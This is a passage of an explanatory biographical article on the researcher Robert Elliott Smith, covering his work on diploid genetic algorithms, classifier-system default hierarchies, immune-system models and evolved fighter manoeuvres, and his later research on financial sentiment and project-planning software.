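# Robert Elliott Smith: a career from evolutionary computation to public writing on algorithmic bias

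## Career outline and doctoral work on genetic algorithms at Alabama

Robert Elliott Smith is an engineer and artificial intelligence researcher who trained at the University of Alabama. He spent roughly his first two decades of research on evolutionary computation, a family of computing methods modelled on natural selection. In 2019 he published *Rage Inside the Machine*, a book for general readers about prejudice in algorithms.

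Smith taught at Alabama, where he became an associate professor. In 1997 he moved to Bristol to direct a research centre at the University of the West of England. He left in 2005 and then joined University College London (UCL), where he is an honorary senior research fellow in the computer science department. He also co-founded BOXARR, a company whose software helps engineers manage very complicated projects, and was director of AI and data science at Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre.

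Most of these facts come from Smith's own website and from publishers' and speakers' biographies, which usually repeat what their subject supplied. His technical papers appear under "R. E. Smith" or "Robert E. Smith", names he shares with other researchers, so a search by name alone also turns up work that isn't his.

### How a genetic algorithm works

Goldberg, Deb and Korb, in *An Investigation of Messy Genetic Algorithms*, a report from Alabama, defined genetic algorithms as "search procedures based on the mechanics of natural selection and natural genetics". A small packing puzzle shows the mechanics, and one of Smith's first papers used a larger version. A bag holds 10 kilograms, and four objects weigh 5, 4, 3 and 2 kilograms and are worth 9, 6, 5 and 4 points. A string of four digits describes a packing, with 1 for each object packed and 0 for each left out, so 1011 packs everything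 except the second object.

The algorithm starts with a population of random strings, say 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0100, and scores each for fitness, which here is the total value in the bag, or zero if the bag is overweight. The four strings score 15, 9, 14 and 6. Selection then draws parents at random with chances in proportion to fitness, so each draw has a 15 in 44 chance of picking 1100 and a 6 in 44 chance of picking 0100.

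Crossover cuts two parents at the same place and swaps their tails. If 1100 meets 0011 and the cut falls after the first digit, the children are 1011 and 0100. The first child is worth 18, more than either parent, and is the best possible packing. Finally, mutation flips an occasional digit at random. This can restore digits the population has lost, since crossover can only reshuffle those that some member still has. The children then replace the parents, and the cycle starts again.

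After enough cycles, nearly every string in the population is 1011. That is fine as long as the puzzle stays the same. If the limit drops to 6 kilograms, the best packing becomes 0101, worth 10, and 1011 scores zero. Crossing 1011 with itself gives 1011, so only mutation can help. Flipping the first bit produces 0011, worth 9, and the population is likely to settle there, because 0101 is two more flips away and both strings in between score worse. If the limit later returns to 10 kilograms, 1011 is no longer in the population and the search has to find it again.

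### Diploidy as a memory

Smith's early work with David E. Goldberg was about this kind of forgetting. Goldberg was an associate professor in Alabama's engineering mechanics department and already a leading figure in the small field of genetic algorithms. He had taken a PhD at the University of Michigan, where John Holland invented the method, and had led a project there that applied genetic algorithms to the control of natural gas pipelines, according to Pearson's author biography, *David E. Goldberg*. Alabama's department also housed the Clearinghouse for Genetic Algorithms, which issued research reports. At the field's second international conference, held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 1987, Goldberg had four papers in the programme, which Grefenstette's *Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1987) reprints. He wrote one of them with Smith, whose other publications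 that year included a study of how to shape beams that bend.

Goldberg and Smith (1987), *Nonstationary function optimization using genetic algorithm with dominance and diploidy*, starts from the observation that real problems change over time and often change back. "History does repeat itself," they wrote, so a search method should keep some record of answers that once worked. They took a mechanism for this from diploid organisms, such as peas and people, which carry two copies of each gene. A dominance rule determines which copy takes effect. Most genetic algorithms imitate simpler, haploid organisms, which have one copy of each gene. Goldberg and Smith attributed this to early researchers' success with single strings on problems that did not change.

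By then, diploidy had existed in computing for twenty years. In the version that Holland and his student Roy Hollstien developed, each gene has one of three forms: a 0, a dominant 1 that overrides a 0, or a recessive 1 that is overridden by it. The table shows which value takes effect for each pair.

| First copy | with 0 | with recessive 1 | with dominant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recessive 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
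| Dominant 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

While the weight limit is loose, the best packing includes the heaviest object, so 1s spread in the gene for that object. When the limit tightens, a solution with a dominant 1 still packs the object and scores badly. A solution with a 0 and a recessive 1 leaves the object out and has the same fitness as one with two 0s, so selection cannot act against the hidden 1. When the limit loosens again, two parents that each carry the hidden 1 can produce a child with two recessive 1s, which the table maps to a 1. Mutation can also turn a recessive 1 into a dominant one, which takes effect at once.

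Textbook population genetics shows how strong the protection is. Suppose a tenth of all genes at this position are 1s, and solutions that pack the object leave half as many offspring as those that do not. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, every 1 is exposed to selection. Ignoring luck and mutation, only about one gene in 9,000 is still a 1 after ten generations, so a population of a few hundred would have none. With recessive 1s and random mating, only the one solution in a hundred that inherits two 1s leaves fewer offspring at first, and as 1s become rarer, a smaller share of them occur in pairs. After ten generations, nearly 7 per cent of the genes are still 1s.

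Goldberg and Smith tested the idea on a knapsack puzzle with 17 objects, which allows 131,072 packings. The weight limit alternated between two values, and the puzzle was "blind", meaning the algorithm received only the scores. They compared an ordinary genetic algorithm with two diploid ones, one with a fixed dominance rule and one whose rule could evolve. The version with evolving dominance adapted faster after each switch than the other two. The table shows the weakness of fixed dominance. If 1 always dominates 0, a diploid individual can carry an unexpressed 0 but never an unexpressed 1. Goldberg and Smith called these results a proof of principle, which is fair for one puzzle with two alternating states.

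By 1992, Goldberg had moved to Illinois and Smith was on the Alabama staff. That year they published a longer article, *Diploidy and Dominance in Artificial Genetic Search*, which argued that hidden, or recessive, genes help a genetic algorithm in two ways. They increase population diversity, the variety of solutions the algorithm keeps at once, without damaging good solutions as a high mutation rate does. They also act as a loose, distributed memory of recurring conditions, because the hidden genes depend on past conditions.

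Later research has supported the first claim more than the second. *Polyploidy and Discontinuous Heredity Effect on Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2013) points out that the 1987 test only alternated between two states, whereas real conditions may return out of order or not at all. It also cites Ng and Wong's argument that diploid populations do well simply because they converge slowly and so have more variety left when conditions change. Lewis, Hart and Ritchie, in *A Comparison of Dominance Mechanisms and Simple Mutation on Non-stationary Problems*, tested several diploid algorithms and agreed with the 1987 paper that two copies are of little use unless dominance can change. But an ordinary algorithm with a simple mutation scheme also did well, which suggests that a fresh supply of variety may be enough. However, Shabash and Wiese (2015), in *Diploidy in evolutionary algorithms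 for dynamic optimization problems*, found that a diploid algorithm relocated the best solution faster than a haploid one when the search space was large, even though both used the same amount of genetic information. Their design applied dominance to the whole string at once instead of gene by gene.

Huang and Ou's *What Makes a Redundant Representation Remember?* (September 2026) is the most direct test of the memory claim. It starts from a gap in the original reasoning. The calculation above shows that a single hidden gene survives, but a remembered packing is a combination of genes, and nothing in the dominance table keeps a combination together. In standard diploid inheritance, each position in the child draws one of a parent's two copies independently, so combinations are reshuffled every generation even while the individual genes survive.

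Huang and Ou used strings of 100 digits and a target that alternated between two states differing in 50 positions. They separately varied how well the hidden copy was shielded from selection and whether the two copies mixed in inheritance or stayed in separate lines of descent. With full shielding, the hidden copies held about 1.3 of a possible 50 bits of information about the returning target when the copies mixed, and 21.4 when they stayed in separate lines. Weakening the shielding had a much smaller effect. The conventional diploid arrangement performed worse than an ordinary genetic algorithm with twice the population, which is the fair comparison because both store the same amount.

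Even with separate lines, the benefit was slight. With a perfect score set at 1, the two-copy method scored 0.010 higher than the ordinary algorithm when old targets came back every 40 generations, and 0.078 lower when every target was new. With longer gaps between changes it did worse even on recurring targets, because the hidden copy drifted towards the state that had just ended. An earlier version of Huang and Ou's experiment had shown a 43 per cent improvement. They found that nearly all of it arose because they had given the ordinary algorithm a weaker form of crossover, which is a reason for caution about older comparisons too.

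They report a bias in their measure of stored information, which gave about 6.7 bits in a case where the true figure was zero. That bias is too small to explain the gap between 1.3 and 21.4. They used one family of test problems and did not rerun the knapsack problem. On balance, the faster recovery that Goldberg and Smith saw in 1987 probably came more from leftover variety than from remembered packings.

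### Rules and exceptions

Smith's dissertation, *Default Hierarchy Formation and Memory Exploitation in Learning Classifier Systems*, dates from 1991. Goldberg co-wrote Smith's main papers on default hierarchies around that time and probably supervised the dissertation.

A learning classifier system is a program that learns a set of if-then rules, using feedback to score the rules and a genetic algorithm to create new ones. Holland designed the first, and Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, describes the form that became standard in the 1980s. The program receives a description of its situation as a string of 0s and 1s. Each rule has a condition written in 0, 1 and #, where # accepts either digit, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. All the rules that match then bid for the right to act. A rule's bid depends on its strength, which is its running score, and on its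 specificity, the share of its condition that is not #:

bid = β × specificity × strength

where β is a small constant. Higher bids have a better chance of winning, as in a weighted lottery.

The winning rule passes its bid to the rules that acted just before it and collects any reward its action brings. Holland named this scheme the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing water to a fire, because credit moves back along the chain to the rules that set up a success. From time to time, the genetic algorithm breeds new rules from strong ones and deletes weak ones. Rules can also post internal messages that other rules can read on the next step, which gives the program a short-term memory. The "memory exploitation" in Smith's title refers to the use of this memory.

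A default hierarchy is a rule set in which a general rule covers most cases and more specific rules override it for the exceptions. The standard example is that all dogs are friendly except the neighbour's. To see the saving in rules, make the exception a little narrower: the neighbour's dog is unfriendly when it is eating. Let the first digit mean "dog", the second "the neighbour's" and the third "eating". Two rules are enough:

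- 1## → friendly
- 111 → unfriendly

Without overriding, the friendly cases need two rules, 10# and 1#0, for a total of three. Each further condition on the exception adds another rule. A hierarchy also lets a program start with a crude but mostly correct rule and refine it later.

The bidding formula is supposed to make the override work. If both rules have a strength of 100 and β is 0.1, the exception bids 10 and the default bids 3.3, so the exception usually wins when the dog is eating. But the strengths do not stay equal. Suppose each correct answer earns 10. A rule that keeps winning and being right gains strength until its bid equals its reward. The exception reaches that point at a strength of 100, and the default reaches it at 300 because its bid counts only a third of its strength. Both rules then bid 10, so the exception no longer has the advantage that specificity was meant to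 give it.

The default reaches 300 only because the exception has been winning the cases the default would get wrong. Once the bids draw level, the default begins to win some of those cases. Its strength falls, the exception recovers its lead, and the default starts to climb again. Rule discovery adds to the problem because the genetic algorithm breeds from strong rules and deletes weak ones. A default with three times the strength of its exception produces more offspring, while the exception is more likely to be deleted. Each rule's score depends on which other rules are present, and a single strength figure can't represent that dependence.

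Smith and Goldberg worked on the problem in a series of papers between 1990 and 1992, including *Variable Default Hierarchy Separation in a Classifier System* and *Reinforcement Learning with Classifier Systems: Adaptive Default Hierarchy Formation*. The "separation" in the first title is the gap between the bids of a default rule and its exception. They proposed letting this gap adjust as the system learned, so that the program no longer relied on a fixed bonus for specific rules.

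Holland's full design had proved hard to get working, and interest was already fading when Stewart Wilson introduced XCS in 1995. XCS bases a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts its reward, rather than on how much reward it collects. This made classifier systems far more dependable, and XCS became the leading design, but it left no room for default hierarchies. "All dogs are friendly" is wrong about some dogs, so XCS judges it inaccurate on its own and removes it, even if it would be useful with an exception attached. Looking back in 2014, Bull noted that modern systems no longer used default hierarchies and named a single exception, a 2010 paper by Smith and colleagues. Smith had returned to the idea almost twenty years after his dissertation, with a system that scored rules by mutual information, a statistical measure of how much knowing one thing narrows down another. He and M.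 K. Jiang tried it with default hierarchies on protein structure prediction.

Others have since tried to fit exceptions into XCS itself. *XCS-DH* (2016) attributes the abandonment of default hierarchies to the difficulty of credit assignment, which means deciding how much of a reward each rule deserves. It proposes putting the default and the exception inside one rule with two conditions and scoring the pair as a unit, so that there is no credit to divide. In preliminary tests on logical functions, the program used these combined rules heavily. It learned more slowly than plain XCS on some functions, because richer rules create more possibilities to search, but faster on a hard function that suited rules with exceptions.

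## Research posts in Alabama and Bristol: diverse populations and fighter manoeuvres

At Alabama, by his own account, Smith taught one of the first graduate courses on genetic algorithms and led a laboratory for AI in engineering. Much of the work he published was practical. In the mid-1990s he and his colleagues used genetic algorithms to schedule power stations, design transformers and route cables, and trained neural networks to predict the damage that orbital debris would do to the space station. The Small Business Advocate's biography, *Robert Smith*, lists NASA, Boeing and the US Army's Strategic Defense Command among the organisations he did research for.

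### An immune system made of bit strings

In the early 1990s Smith worked with Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, and Alan Perelson of Los Alamos National Laboratory on a problem that requires visible differences between individuals, not the variety that diploidy hides within them. An immune system must recognise an enormous range of foreign molecules, or antigens, and no single antibody can match them all. The solution is therefore the whole population of antibodies, so a genetic algorithm that converges on one string has failed, however good that string is.

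In *Using Genetic Algorithms to Explore Pattern Recognition in the Immune System*, Forrest, Javornik and colleagues (1993) represented antibodies and antigens as strings of 64 digits. An antibody scores one point, up to 64, for each position where its digit differs from the antigen's, much as a key's ridges fit a lock's gaps. The simplest hard case has two equally common antigens, one all 0s and the other all 1s, because an antibody that matches one perfectly scores 0 against the other.

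Scoring antibodies by their average match doesn't work here. An antibody with forty 1s scores 40 against the first antigen and 24 against the second, an average of 32, and every other possible antibody also averages 32. Selection therefore can't favour any antibody over another, and chance eventually fills the population with near-copies of one string.

Forrest and her co-authors instead made the antibodies compete:

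1. Pick one antigen at random.
2. Pick a random sample of antibodies and match each against it.
3. Add the best antibody's match score to its fitness, and give the others nothing.
4. Repeat many times, typically for three times as many rounds as there are antibodies, and then breed the next generation.

To see why this protects a minority, suppose 99 antibodies out of 100 are all 1s and one is all 0s, with samples of 30 and 300 rounds. In about 150 rounds the antigen is all 0s, and the 99 share 9,600 points, or about 97 each. In the other 150 the antigen is all 1s, and only the all-0s antibody can match it. That antibody is in the sample 30 per cent of the time, so it wins about 45 rounds and 2,880 points. If the chance of reproducing is proportional to fitness, its copies make up 23 per cent of the next generation. Almost every sample then contains at least one of them, so both groups earn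 9,600 points and the following generation splits evenly.

This sketch leaves out crossover and mutation. The experiment included both, and a population that started at 99 to 1 still reached an even split in fewer than ten generations. Populations that started at random evolved both answers and kept them. When three antigens made up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the total, the most common antigen had the most matching antibodies and the rarest had the fewest.

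An older technique, fitness sharing, gets a similar result by taking points away from individuals that have many close neighbours, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as close. Forrest, Perelson and Smith (1992) showed mathematically that the competition for antigens that arises from matching has much the same effect. The main setting left to choose is the sample size, which controls how specialised the antibodies become.

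In a three-digit example with the antigens 000, 011 and 110, the antibody 101 is a generalist that matches each antigen in two places. The specialist 111 matches 000 in all three places but each of the others in only one. The experiment extended this pattern to 66 digits, so a generalist scored 44 against every antigen, while a specialist scored 66 against its own antigen and 22 against each of the other two.

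A lone specialist in a large population of generalists wins whenever it is sampled against its own antigen, which is one sampling in three. Its expected score is a generalist's multiplied by half the sample size, so it breaks even in samples of two and scores one and a half times as much in samples of three. A lone generalist among equal numbers of the three types of specialist wins only when the rest of the sample lacks the right specialist. This happens 44 per cent of the time in samples of three, often enough for generalists to spread, but under 3 per cent of the time in samples of ten, which is too rare for them to spread.

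The mathematical analysis predicted only generalists at a sample size of two, a mixture at three and almost only specialists at ten. The experiments matched these predictions at two and ten, but at three they produced only generalists. The mixture appeared at six, and specialists dominated from seven upwards.

Forrest and colleagues wrote that the results appeared to confirm the theory, given that it assumed an infinite population and left out crossover. The effect was in the predicted direction, but the mixture needed samples twice as large as predicted. Population size is probably not the reason, because 20 runs with 1,000 antibodies instead of 100 still produced only generalists. Crossover is a more likely cause because it keeps breaking up specialists. A child of two different specialists usually matches neither parent's antigen well.

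They also measured how many antigens a population could cover at once, with samples fixed at 15 per cent of the population.

| Antibodies in the population | Most antigens covered | Perfect antibodies per antigen at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 14 |
| 100 | 5 | 18 |
| 200 | 11 | 15 |

The rule of thumb was about 15 antibodies per antigen, which is a best case because the averages exclude any run that had lost an antigen by generation 500. Forrest and her co-authors compared the figure with a rough estimate of 100 different antibodies per antigen in a real immune system, but conceded that the comparison was not quite fair. A real immune system can recognise an antigen with fewer antibodies, though less reliably. The model also covers only recognition, not how the body neutralises what it has recognised.

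They were surprised that two antigens differing in a single digit could still support two separate groups of antibodies when samples were large enough. This happens because the winner of a round takes all the points, so an antibody that beats a rival by 64 to 63 gets the same points as one that wins by 64 to 0.

The work was also relevant to learning classifier systems, in which matching rules bid for the right to act. Forrest and her co-authors concluded that a simple bidding contest is enough to maintain several kinds of solution. The problem was easier in their model, though, because match quality could be measured immediately. A classifier system has to learn the strengths that determine its bids, and Smith's default hierarchies had run into difficulty at that step.

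### Evolving fighter manoeuvres

In 1993 Smith and Bruce Dike began publishing on the use of classifier systems to find new tactics for fighter aircraft. The project produced papers until 2004, with Raman Mehra, B. Ravichandran and Adel El-Fallah joining as co-authors.

The aircraft was the X-31, an experimental fighter designed to stay controllable at extreme angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too steep, the wing stalls, and most aircraft then spin or tumble. The Los Angeles Times' *New Experimental Fighter Can Turn on a Dime, Pentagon Says* reported that a Navy test pilot had held the X-31 at 70 degrees for about 40 seconds, while other advanced American fighters commonly stayed below 20 to 45 degrees. Pilots had little experience of fighting in such an aircraft, and what they had learned in others might be wrong for this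 one.

Smith and Dike's system looked for tactics in AASPEM, a computer simulation of air combat, with the X-31 facing one conventional fighter at close range. Each rule linked a description of the situation to a manoeuvre, and the scores came from the results of simulated engagements. Simulation let the system try tactics without risk to a pilot or the time limits of a live exercise.

The design was close to Holland's original, which often did poorly even on simple problems, so in 1999 the team asked why it had worked on a complicated one. They pointed to differences in how they assigned credit and encoded actions, but thought the most important reason might be that they wanted the system to discover tactics, not to fly the aircraft. A controller has to be right at every moment, while a search for tactics succeeds if it finds one good manoeuvre that people can study afterwards.

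By that standard it succeeded. Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000), in *Classifier systems in combat*, reported that the evolved manoeuvres exploited the X-31's abilities beyond the stall and that fighter test pilots had judged them favourably. One manoeuvre resembled the Herbst manoeuvre, a tight reversal of direction already known to engineers. The real X-31 first flew that turn in April 1993, within a radius of 475 feet, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *29 Apr 1993*. The resemblance makes the evolved manoeuvre less novel but more believable, since the search had found something that works in the air.

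The pilots did object that the opponent followed a fixed strategy. A manoeuvre that beats such an opponent may work only against that strategy, and a human pilot would change tactics after being caught once. So the team let both aircraft learn. Smith and colleagues found that each side developed interesting strategies, but it became hard to tell whether either was improving.

They attributed this to the red queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A rising score against a fixed opponent means better tactics, but when both sides learn, a flat score can mean that both have improved equally or that neither has improved. Tactics may also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that a discarded rule becomes useful again. Testing new rules against old opponents helps to tell these cases apart, though it can't show how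 the rules would do against an opponent nobody has simulated. Smith, Dike and colleagues (2001) continued to work on the version of the problem in which both sides learn in *Two-Sided, Genetics-Based Learning to Discover Novel Fighter Combat Maneuvers*.

All these results came from simulation, and a genetic algorithm will exploit a simulator's errors as readily as an aircraft's real strengths. This risk is greatest beyond the stall, where airflow is hardest to model. The pilots' approval offers some protection because they knew how real aircraft behave, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a flight test.

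A more recent US military programme illustrates the gap between simulation and flight. Its AI-piloted X-62 has flown dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, Aerospace America reported. Reaching that point took 21 test flights, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2024).

### Bristol, software agents and journals

The fighter work continued in Bristol, where Smith ran the Intelligent Computer Systems Centre until 2005. The computer science bibliography dblp lists both his Bristol and Alabama affiliations.

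Much of the new work in Bristol concerned software agents, programs that act on their own and interact over a network. Smith and Nick Taylor published a framework for evolution among agents in 1998, according to Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Robert E Smith*. British Telecom, one of Smith's research sponsors, had an obvious interest in such programs, and its technology journal published papers by Smith and his colleagues in 1999 and 2000. The second combined ideas from genetics and economics.

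Independent agents run on different machines and on their own schedules, with no central program to score them all and choose the parents. Each agent therefore has to find its own partners, and which agents meet affects how much variety the population keeps. In 2003 Smith and C. Bonacina examined this restricted mating and its implications for evolutionary computation in general. Smith also returned to immune systems between 2003 and 2005, in papers with Susan Stepney and others on how to build a sounder theory of algorithms modelled on them.

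Smith also edited conference proceedings and served as an associate editor of two journals, *Evolutionary Computation* and *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*. The Small Business Advocate lists both editorships without dates. Smith gives 1996–2017 for the first and 1993–1996 for the second, which can't be right, because the IEEE journal published its first issue in 1997. *Evolutionary Computation* began in 1993, so the dates are probably swapped. If so, Smith was an associate editor of *Evolutionary Computation* from 1993 to 1996 and of the IEEE journal from 1996 to 2017.

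## University College London and work in industry: uncertainty, financial narratives and complex projects

After leaving Bristol in 2005, Smith divided his time between University College London and a software company. His research moved to finance and to how people make decisions when they can't know what will happen.

Smith's own website says he is an honorary senior research fellow in UCL's Department of Computer Science, where he advises PhD students. Other biographies are less precise. WOMADelaide's *Big Tech, data ethics and bias in the age of algorithms*, a festival page from 2020, calls him a "faculty member". The Small Business Advocate describes him as a part-time senior research fellow, without the word "honorary". The most recent biography, Speakers Associates' *Dr Robert Smith*, lists him as a "Senior Honorary Fellow". It was offering bookings for 2027, so his link with UCL was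 probably still current in late 2026. None of these biographies gives a start date, but Smith was publishing with UCL colleagues by 2014.

### Acting on a story

By 2014 UCL had also set up the Centre for the Study of Decision-Making Uncertainty, with Smith as a founding member. David Tuckett, a psychoanalyst who had written a book about financial markets, led it. The consultancy Volterra said the centre's members included computer scientists, mathematicians and AI specialists. In a blog post, *UCL Centre for The Study of Decision-Making Uncertainty*, Smith wrote that economics and AI had both neglected emotional conviction and imagination. He thought these often helped people to decide well, but could also lead them to make serious mistakes.

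The Centre's main idea was conviction narrative theory, the theory that people facing deep uncertainty act on stories that make them feel confident enough to commit. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from risk in 1921. A roulette player faces risk, because she can list every outcome and work out the odds. A company considering a factory for a product nobody has sold yet has to decide without being able to do either.

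According to the theory, the company's managers put together a story about the future from what they know, their beliefs about cause and effect, and the rules of thumb of their trade. They imagine acting on the story and respond to how the outcome feels. They invest if their excitement about possible gains outweighs their anxiety about possible losses. The story then helps them justify the decision and recruit supporters. But a convincing story can still be wrong, and if a whole market adopts it, people may stop discussing their doubts.

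Tuckett, Smith and their colleagues looked for traces of this in written text. Their measure, the relative sentiment shift, is simple:

sentiment = (excitement words − anxiety words) ÷ characters of text

Suppose a news archive contains a million characters one month, with 600 excitement words and 400 anxiety words. The score is the difference, 200 per million characters. The next month the archive grows to 1.5 million characters, with 750 excitement words and 900 anxiety words, and the score falls to minus 100 per million. Although there are more excitement words than before, their rate has dropped from 600 to 500 per million, while the rate for anxiety words has risen from 400 to 600.

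Each list has about 150 ordinary English words, such as "encouraging" and "excels" for excitement and "jitter" and "panics" for anxiety. Neither contains financial terms.

### Sentiment before the 2008 crisis

The Bank of England published the group's best-known application in January 2018 as a working paper, *News and narratives in financial systems*, by Nyman, Kapadia and colleagues. Smith was the last of its six authors, two of whom had worked on it at the Bank. The details below come from the paper's July 2017 draft, which used three collections of text.

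| Text | Period | Average amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Bank's internal daily market commentary | January 2000 to July 2010 | 26 documents a month |
| Reuters news from London | January 1996 to September 2014 | 6,123 articles a month |
| Research reports from 14 brokers | June 2010 to June 2013 | About 100 documents a month |

Only the first two sources cover the crisis. Nyman and colleagues rescaled each series to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reuters sentiment averaged 1.08 during the boom, between July 2003 and June 2007, then dropped to −0.40 in June 2007. By August it was about six standard deviations below its boom average, using the standard deviation from the boom. Sentiment in the Bank's commentary fell later, with a sharp drop in January 2008. Most of the movement in sentiment came from anxiety, which varied more than excitement.

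The Reuters series therefore fell about 15 months before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Credit markets were already in trouble by the summer of 2007, however, so the fall came too late to be a useful warning. An earlier warning would have had to come from the high, steady sentiment of the preceding years, but sentiment can also be high because the economy is healthy. Nyman and colleagues acknowledged that the warning signs appeared with hindsight, and left it to later work to test how well the measure separates signals from noise.

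The researchers also measured consensus. A program sorted the Reuters articles into topics by the words they used, and the researchers calculated how evenly the articles were spread. They used entropy, which is 2 bits if articles divide equally among four topics and 0 if they all fall into one. They counted low entropy as consensus, and it stayed low from March 2006 to March 2008. Nyman and colleagues interpreted this as a mainly excited consensus forming before the crash. But low entropy only shows that many articles cover the same subject, and those articles may disagree. The interpretation also fits poorly with mid-2007, when consensus peaked and the largest group of articles was about weak credit conditions and economic uncertainty.

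The word counts are cruder than the theory behind them. A phrase such as "not worried" adds to the anxiety count, for example. This mattered little, since the new Reuters series had a correlation of 0.99 with the original when the researchers dropped words that closely followed a negation. When they instead used other researchers' lists of positive and negative words, the correlation was still 0.84. That makes the result more robust, but it weakens the case for conviction narrative theory in particular, since a general count of good and bad news would show much the same rise and fall.

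### Does sentiment move the economy?

Nyman and colleagues used Granger tests to find out which came first. These tests check whether the past values of one series improve forecasts of another beyond what the other's own past provides. They paired the sentiment series with six indicators, including consumer confidence, market volatility and business expectations, and tested both levels and changes. Sentiment helped to predict the other indicator in 9 of the 27 tests they reported, and the other indicator helped to predict sentiment in 2 of 27. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in each direction, but one of the two results where the indicator predicted sentiment was far too strong to be due to chance.

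In a more practical test, forecasts based on the broker reports accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in monthly changes in the University of Michigan's index of American consumer sentiment, against 11 per cent for economists' consensus forecasts. However, the broker archive covers only 37 months.

In a separate model of the British economy, a fall in sentiment as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 moved share prices by up to 7.3 per cent. Employment and industrial production also responded, and the effects lasted nearly 20 months.

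None of this rules out a common cause. If banks discover large losses, journalists can write anxious articles the same day, while companies may take months to cut production. Sentiment would then predict the fall in output without causing it. Nyman and colleagues were careful on this point, calling the evidence from their economic model "indicative" and putting "cause" in quotation marks. Smith was less careful in his blog post *Economics of the Feelings We Share*, where he wrote that the results showed feelings about narratives affecting markets, productivity and employment "rather than the other way around". The tests support the weaker claim that sentiment often carries early information. In the abstract of the 2021 version, which does not list Smith as an author, Nyman, Kapadia and Tuckett were still cautious, writing that their measures "appear to influence economic variables".

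Smith also supervised a PhD student, Ilya Zheludev, who studied whether Twitter messages about a share contain information about its later price. In *When can social media lead financial markets?*, Zheludev, Smith and Aste (2014) used information theory to measure how much the messages revealed about later prices. They found that the sentiment of messages contained statistically significant advance information about the S&P 500 index and a limited number of individual stocks, and more than the number of messages alone did.

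In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Smith explained that the information was mostly about "cool" brands that appealed to the kind of people who used Twitter. That is plausible, though anyone who tests a range of shares can usually find something that the successful ones have in common. Smith considered it a strength that the study did not simulate a trading strategy, because such simulations depend on doubtful assumptions about trading costs. But this also means that an investor can't tell from the study whether the information was worth enough to cover those costs.

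### The argument against probabilities

In a 40-page article, *Idealizations of Uncertainty, and Lessons from Artificial Intelligence*, Smith (2016) argued that economics and AI have the same problem. Many economists accept Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty but in effect drop it by assuming that people carry subjective probabilities in their heads, an approach that Leonard Savage formalised in 1954. This assumption treats unquantifiable uncertainty as ordinary risk.

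Smith thought that AI researchers had already learned how hard it is to anticipate every situation. Decades earlier, they had tried to write down human expertise as logical rules in programs called expert systems. These programs were brittle, meaning that they failed in situations their builders hadn't anticipated, and adding ever more knowledge became unmanageable. Users began to call them "decision support systems" and put a person between the program and the decision. Probabilities don't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to list the possible outcomes before assigning numbers to them.

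In a blog post about the article, *Uncertainty has become a Wishful Mnemonic*, Smith explained why this matters more for economists. An engineer needn't care whether a useful program reasons as people do, but an economist who is modelling people must. A "wishful mnemonic" is a word for something human that is applied to a computation without evidence that the two are alike, and Smith thought "uncertainty" had become one. He wrote that people are uncertain about the world, but the world itself is not uncertain.

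Economists usually reply that nobody needs to calculate anything. Savage proved that people whose choices meet certain rules of consistency behave *as if* they assigned probabilities to outcomes, and that may be enough to predict what they do. But people often break those rules. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, most prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, and they still prefer the first urn when the prize is for drawing a black ball. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. This supports Smith's view that the standard model describes people badly, but it doesn't establish that conviction narratives describe them better.

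The part about AI has dated more. Smith wrote that AI still depended on listing all future possibilities and searching through them, and concluded that without human help it was no nearer to coping with radical uncertainty. Before publication he added comments on AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten a leading Go player in four of five games. In a blog post about the article's acceptance, he said AlphaGo used "massive computation" to score board positions and then massive lookahead, and he objected to a programmer's use of the word "intuition" for it.

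Go suits Smith's argument because every legal move can be listed and a win at Go proves little about open-ended situations. But he played down the fact that AlphaGo learned its scores from games instead of taking them from rules that programmers wrote. Later language models fit his description of AI even less well, because they respond to open-ended requests without first listing every possible future.

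### BOXARR and the design of warships

Smith's company worked on a more practical kind of uncertainty, the tendency of large engineering projects to run late. When the University of Southampton (2005) announced the company, 23 of Britain's 25 largest weapons programmes had missed their delivery dates or were expected to.

BOXARR and Plexus Planning, which some biographies mention separately, are the same company. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for BOXARR LIMITED (04873279)*, it was called Plexus Systems from August 2003, ACSIAN from February 2004 and Plexus Planning from February 2008, and has been called BOXARR since June 2015.

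Smith's part in the founding is less clear. The University of Southampton named two co-founders, the engineering professor Jim Scanlan and Ian Poccachard of Rolls-Royce, and mentioned six other engineers and academics without naming them. Smith may have been one of the six. He has never been a registered director or secretary, but a co-founder need not be either. He was writing papers on project failure with Scanlan by 2007. When the company took its present name, Smith wrote in *My Company is now BOXARR* that he had "helped found" it about a decade earlier.

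The software draws each task in a project as a box, with an arrow to every task that needs its results. Loops cause much of the difficulty. A ship's hull has to be large enough to carry the ship's weight, the weight depends on the engine, and the engine has to be powerful enough to drive the hull. Designers must guess one of the three, work out the other two from it and then correct the guess.

Loops also disrupt schedules. Suppose each pass through a loop takes ten weeks and there is a 30 per cent chance that the result fails its checks and the team has to start again. The work then takes about 14 weeks on average, with a 9 per cent chance of taking at least 30. A plan that includes each task only once would allow ten weeks. The software can simulate a project many times, with varying durations and repeated work, to estimate a range of likely finishing dates.

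The best account of it in use is *Ship Design Process Modeling* (Cooper, Allen and colleagues, 2011), which Smith co-wrote. The US Navy wanted to know which of its ship-design tools were worth the money, but it had little written record of how it designed ships. The knowledge was in the heads of specialists, who used different words for the same thing and gave some words more than one meaning.

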